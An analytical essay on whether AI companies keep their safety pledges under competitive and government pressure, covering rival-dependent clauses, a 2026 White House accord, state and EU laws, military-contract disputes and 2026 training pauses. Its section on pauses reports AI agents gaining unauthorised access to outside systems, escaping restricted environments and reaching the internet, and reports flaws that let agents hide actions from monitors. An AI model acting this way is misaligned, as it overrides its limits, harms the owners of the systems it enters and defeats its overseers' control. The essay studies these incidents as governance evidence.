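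Anthropic justified the February 2026 change largely by arguing that pausing alone would require too great a sacrifice and achieve too little. This is good evidence that competition limited how far it would keep its promise. If it had instead learned that the old safeguards were unnecessary, we could infer little from the change about how much it was willing to sacrifice. Anthropic's argument doesn't show that it lacks scruples, because a company that cares mainly about preventing harm could reach the same conclusion.

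### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy already had an exception for reckless rivals, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses.

| Policy | What rivals would have to do | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | reach a dangerous capability, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | lower its own required safeguards, while admitting the risk and urging the US government to act |
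| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | fail to adopt similar protections | decline to adopt some of its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | adjust its requirements, on conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | come close enough that Anthropic has no significant lead | carry on without a delay |

Under the 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic could loosen its commitments only if a rival behaved dangerously. Since February 2026, its promise to delay has applied only when it has a significant lead over its rivals, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it does. Several companies now have models of similar quality, so the promise may rarely apply.

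A clause like this can be reasonable. Suppose releasing a model without safeguards creates a 2% chance of a disaster. If a rival has already released a similar model, anyone who wants to misuse one can use the rival's, so a second release might raise the chance only to 2.2%. Holding back then prevents a tenth as much harm, and it costs the company more because customers can go to the rival. In the decision rule, c has risen, and m has fallen if the company's scruples are about harm but is unchanged if they are about keeping its word.

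But the clause also weakens the promise, because one company's safeguards now depend on the least careful company in the industry. Suppose five companies would each have a 90% chance of keeping their safeguards if they ignored one another. If each one drops its safeguards as soon as any rival does, the safeguards survive only if all five companies would have kept them on their own. If the five chances are independent, the probability of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A company may also be too quick to conclude that a rival has been careless, since it benefits from that conclusion.

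OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger. Before it lowers a requirement, it has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This stops OpenAI from dropping to the rival's level, but if the rival is very careless, OpenAI could be slightly stricter and still be careless. Google DeepMind's clause has no comparable procedure. The company describes some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one developer adopted them.

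A company can also pledge to hold back depending on what a rival does. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. The charter left OpenAI to decide whether a project qualified.

Companies would have less need for such clauses if they all followed the same standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would resemble the nuclear operators' institute, but without the backing of an insurer or a regulator.

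### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. (Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) They agreed to four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
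- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it is not legally binding, carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that fell short, while Trump spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). The signatories left open the possibility that the measures would later become law.

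The accord also leaves companies a lot of freedom. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could both comply after checks of very different quality. The auditor reports to the company's board, not to the public or a regulator. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had a similar weakness in its early years.

The promise looks fairly shallow for Anthropic and OpenAI, in the sense that Downs and colleagues used for treaties, because both companies already had board committees on safety and had publicly promised to admit outside evaluators. It may require more of xAI, which had not joined the 2023 commitments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his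 ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their companies had scored 73% and 67% on the 2023 commitments, while Nvidia, which signed the accord, had scored 50%, so a signature is a poor guide to which companies have documented their safety work best.

The administration began to follow up in October, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 15 October the task force adopted its charter and commissioned a report on the risks of AI. The task force has 120 days to work out how the government should respond to the technology (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

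The task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* sets out:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards in place |
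| 31 January 2027 | "aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance |

A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) said the meeting added "heft" to the agreement. The meeting made some breaches easier to spot, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies choose the auditor and write the minimum standards, so they could meet every deadline without becoming much safer.

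Wang and colleagues recommended, among other things, that promises be precise and that the public be able to verify them. The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, but it does less to make its promises verifiable. In the decision rule, the deadlines raise p for a missed date, but A is still only embarrassment, unless companies expect a missed deadline to persuade Congress to pass a law.

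### Pledges that became law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

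Within weeks of the new law taking effect in January 2026, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated it by breaking its own safety framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February. Before the law, the dispute would have been only about whether OpenAI had kept its word. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the framework seemed to require extra safeguards against such a model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it thought this one could not.

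The California law gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also a reason to promise less. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. It can also keep its wider ambitions in a separate voluntary document, as Anthropic did in December 2025 when it published a compliance framework for the law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the promise to pause in that policy.

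The fine is also small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. But a lawsuit could do more damage than the fine, since it would force the company to hand over documents and would alarm customers and investors.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million. Both states' laws could face a federal challenge, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws.

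The European Union has the heaviest penalties. Its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act. Companies that signed the safety part agreed to go ahead with a model only if they judged its serious risks acceptable. This commitment does not lapse when a rival is close behind, unlike Anthropic's current promise. Each company sets its own test of acceptable risk but has to justify it to a regulator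 that can fine the company.

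## Costly restraint by AI companies and its possible causes

AI companies have several times had to decide whether restraint was worth a real loss, first over military contracts and then, in 2026, over continuing to train and release their newest models.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2017 Google began helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Several thousand employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. Google said it would not renew the contract, and that June it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It still planned to work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

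Maven was a small contract, but leaked emails suggested that Google had hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. If Google was unlikely to win, it gave up much less than $10 billion.

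Google dropped the ban on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Five months later the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Both accounts of restraint can explain the reversal. Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, which made staff less of a threat to management. Refusing military work had also become more expensive as rivals took it on. In the decision rule, c ≤ pA + m, the expected penalty pA had fallen and the cost c had risen, so the company could abandon its promise even if its scruples, m, stayed the same.

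But the scruples may have changed too. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its founders, including Hassabis, reportedly insisted that their technology not be used for military purposes. By 2025 he may sincerely have come to think that democracies needed military AI, or he may have lost the power to refuse, and his public explanation is consistent with either possibility.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

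In early 2026 the US government threatened to punish Anthropic for limiting how the Pentagon could use its AI. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, but the Pentagon now insisted on "any lawful use". Amodei refused, despite three threats that he listed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon could remove Anthropic from its systems, designate it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force it to drop the limits.

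He gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a promise to obey the law would not have met his objection. He opposed fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was too unreliable, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve it. The first reason is clearly moral, but the second is largely a judgement about quality that could change with better models.

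Anthropic was also giving up very little military work. The Pentagon already used its model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Amodei knew of no case in which the two limits had slowed its adoption. Keeping the limits became expensive only because the government penalized Anthropic for it.

President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 4 March the company received its designation as a supply chain risk (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). Anthropic offered to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost during the transition because US forces were in the middle of major combat operations.

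The dispute with the Pentagon cost Anthropic a $200 million contract, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. That was about five days' revenue at the $14 billion annual rate Anthropic reported in February. The company puts its total lost business in the billions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed that figure.

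The Pentagon had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The second law defines risk more broadly and, in the majority's view, does not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority saw no link between the designation and Anthropic's public statements about safety, and concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. On that reading, the government may lawfully penalise a supplier for the restraint itself.

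Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not ruled on it two days later, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

### Principle or reputation?

This refusal is stronger evidence of a moral disposition than anything Google did, because Amodei refused knowing what the government was threatening. But giving in could also have hurt Anthropic. It had recruited many people who cared about safety, and some might have left. Customers also noticed the dispute, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

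Anthropic's rivals behaved differently. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Trump's order. Sam Altman said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics doubted that the wording achieved this, and OpenAI renegotiated the surveillance terms within days. Public criticism thus changed one company's conduct, and Anthropic may have wanted to avoid the same criticism.

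Suppose that refusing would cost Anthropic the contract, worth 2, and carried a 50% chance of a designation that would cost it 8. The expected cost of refusing is then 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. If Anthropic expected to lose 4 in staff and customers by giving in, its scruples must have been worth at least 2. If it expected to lose 7, it would have refused even without scruples. How strongly the refusal indicates scruples therefore depends on what Anthropic's managers expected before they decided, and the app's later success is little evidence of that.

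Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause dangerous models only two days before Amodei's refusal, arguing that a pause would achieve little while competitors continued. The same argument applied to refusing the Pentagon, which could turn to another supplier, and Amodei even offered to help with the switch. A company that cared only about preventing harm might therefore have given in to the Pentagon too. Anthropic may have felt more strongly about taking part in surveillance itself than about failing to stop others, or it may have been unwilling to fall behind in the AI race, which would have hurt it much more than refusing the Pentagon. Concern for its reputation could also explain the difference, since the public understands a refusal to spy on Americans more easily than a clause about model capabilities.

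Amodei's private comments are a little more useful than his public ones. In an internal post that leaked to The Information, he told staff that OpenAI had cared about placating its employees, while Anthropic cared about preventing abuses. He later apologised for the post's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. He was writing to employees whose loyalty he needed, so even this post is not a neutral record of his motives.

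He also wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, Anthropic gave up more than the Pentagon contract was worth. But the US government wanted to keep advanced AI from China, so the decision probably earned Anthropic some goodwill in Washington. It is weaker evidence of principle than a refusal that angered the same government.

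### Pauses after agents escaped

Later in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their own work.

| Company and date | What came before | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | its agents' attack on Hugging Face | two weeks of training on models it was preparing to release; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems | several weeks of riskier training exercises; external cyber evaluations |
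| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | a research model reached the internet | 11 days of training and internal use of its most advanced models |
| OpenAI, late September | poor results in internal tests | the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic, November | no incident, according to Amodei | at least six weeks on its next model |

OpenAI's August pause followed an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources into safety. Anthropic announced its three incidents on 30 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had drawn attention to the danger. Both companies had outside investigators looking at their systems or about to do so, and both could expect lawsuits if their agents attacked somebody else, so even a company with no scruples would have had good reason to pause.

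The September incident was less visible from outside. A research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI said it contained the problem. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

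The pause therefore seems to have done some good. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses that would let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

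OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This looks costly, because it gave each of them grounds for a complaint. But some could have found traces of the activity in their own records, and concealing it would have made any later lawsuit much worse for OpenAI. The disclosures are good evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but they do little to show whether it acted out of moral concern or to limit its legal risk.

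OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain by fear of exposure, because the worrying results came from its own tests. It could have released the model and hoped that nobody noticed. But millions of users would soon have tested the model's honesty themselves, and a model that exceeded its instructions could have caused another incident like the recent attack at Hugging Face. That attack made the expected penalty for a bad release unusually high, so the decision is weaker evidence of principle than it would have been a year earlier.

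### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of *pre-training* for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Anthropic did not withdraw any model from sale, though some headlines called the delay a pause in releasing models. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that it could last longer if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

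Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using the pause to move more than 100 additional people from building models to safety and security. It was also making the new model's weights harder to steal. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time.

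The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quoted Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the new model would have increased revenue by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion (6 × 1.3 × 0.2). The cost could be far higher if customers moved to a competitor in the meantime and stayed there.

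The company's shares opened about 7% higher that day, a gain of roughly $90 billion at a valuation of around $1.3 trillion. The announcement may not have caused the rise, because the shares had fallen the week before and there were rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But if managers had expected investors to welcome the delay, they could have chosen it for financial rather than moral reasons.

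Anthropic had other reasons to act. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut. Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety laws more likely. Better security for model weights also protects the company's most valuable product.

Still, fear of breaking a promise does not explain this delay well. Since February Anthropic had promised to delay a dangerous model only while it had a significant lead, and Amodei's description of the race makes such a lead doubtful. Anthropic therefore seems to have done more than its policy required. This pause fits a moral disposition better than any other in the table, but Anthropic also gave up less by delaying than it might have, because OpenAI had recently slowed down too.

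### What Anthropic will do alone

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but that slowing the whole field would take coordination between companies and between countries. In his November essay, he asked Congress to turn much of this into law.

| | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
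|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | admits them | every frontier company admits them |
| Dangerous models | has delayed one model by at least six weeks | the government can stop development temporarily |
| Using a new model to help build the next | waits 14 days, as a trial | a wait of 60 to 90 days |

The waiting period is a response to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants for everybody.

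That gap does not make him a hypocrite. Suppose Anthropic loses 4 units for each week it waits alone but only 1 if its rivals must wait too, and that its scruples and the expected penalty together lead it to accept a total loss of up to 8. With the same values, it will then wait two weeks alone and eight weeks under a common rule.

The proposal would also suit a company that cared only about profit. A law would slow Anthropic's competitors, and asking for one places almost no burden on Anthropic until Congress acts. The essay that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published hours later would suit such a company too. They called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and those limits would restrict OpenAI only in the future.

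### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Public statements cannot settle most of these cases, because companies have reason to describe any delay as responsible. A few documents and future decisions could:

- Anthropic's internal forecasts from before 26 February would show whether it expected to lose more by giving in to the Pentagon than by refusing. If it expected refusal to be the more expensive choice, reputation alone cannot explain what it did.
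- Records of its contract disputes would help establish how narrow its limits were. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. The government produced evidence that the company had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).
- California's lawsuit could bring out OpenAI's internal messages about its pauses. They would be most useful if they showed whether safety staff or lawyers first proposed stopping, and whether the company had decided in advance what it would have to fix before it resumed.
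- Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative if a rival releases a much better model first. Waiting longer would then be expensive, and if the work on safety and security is still unfinished, starting on time would show roughly how much restraint it is willing to pay for.
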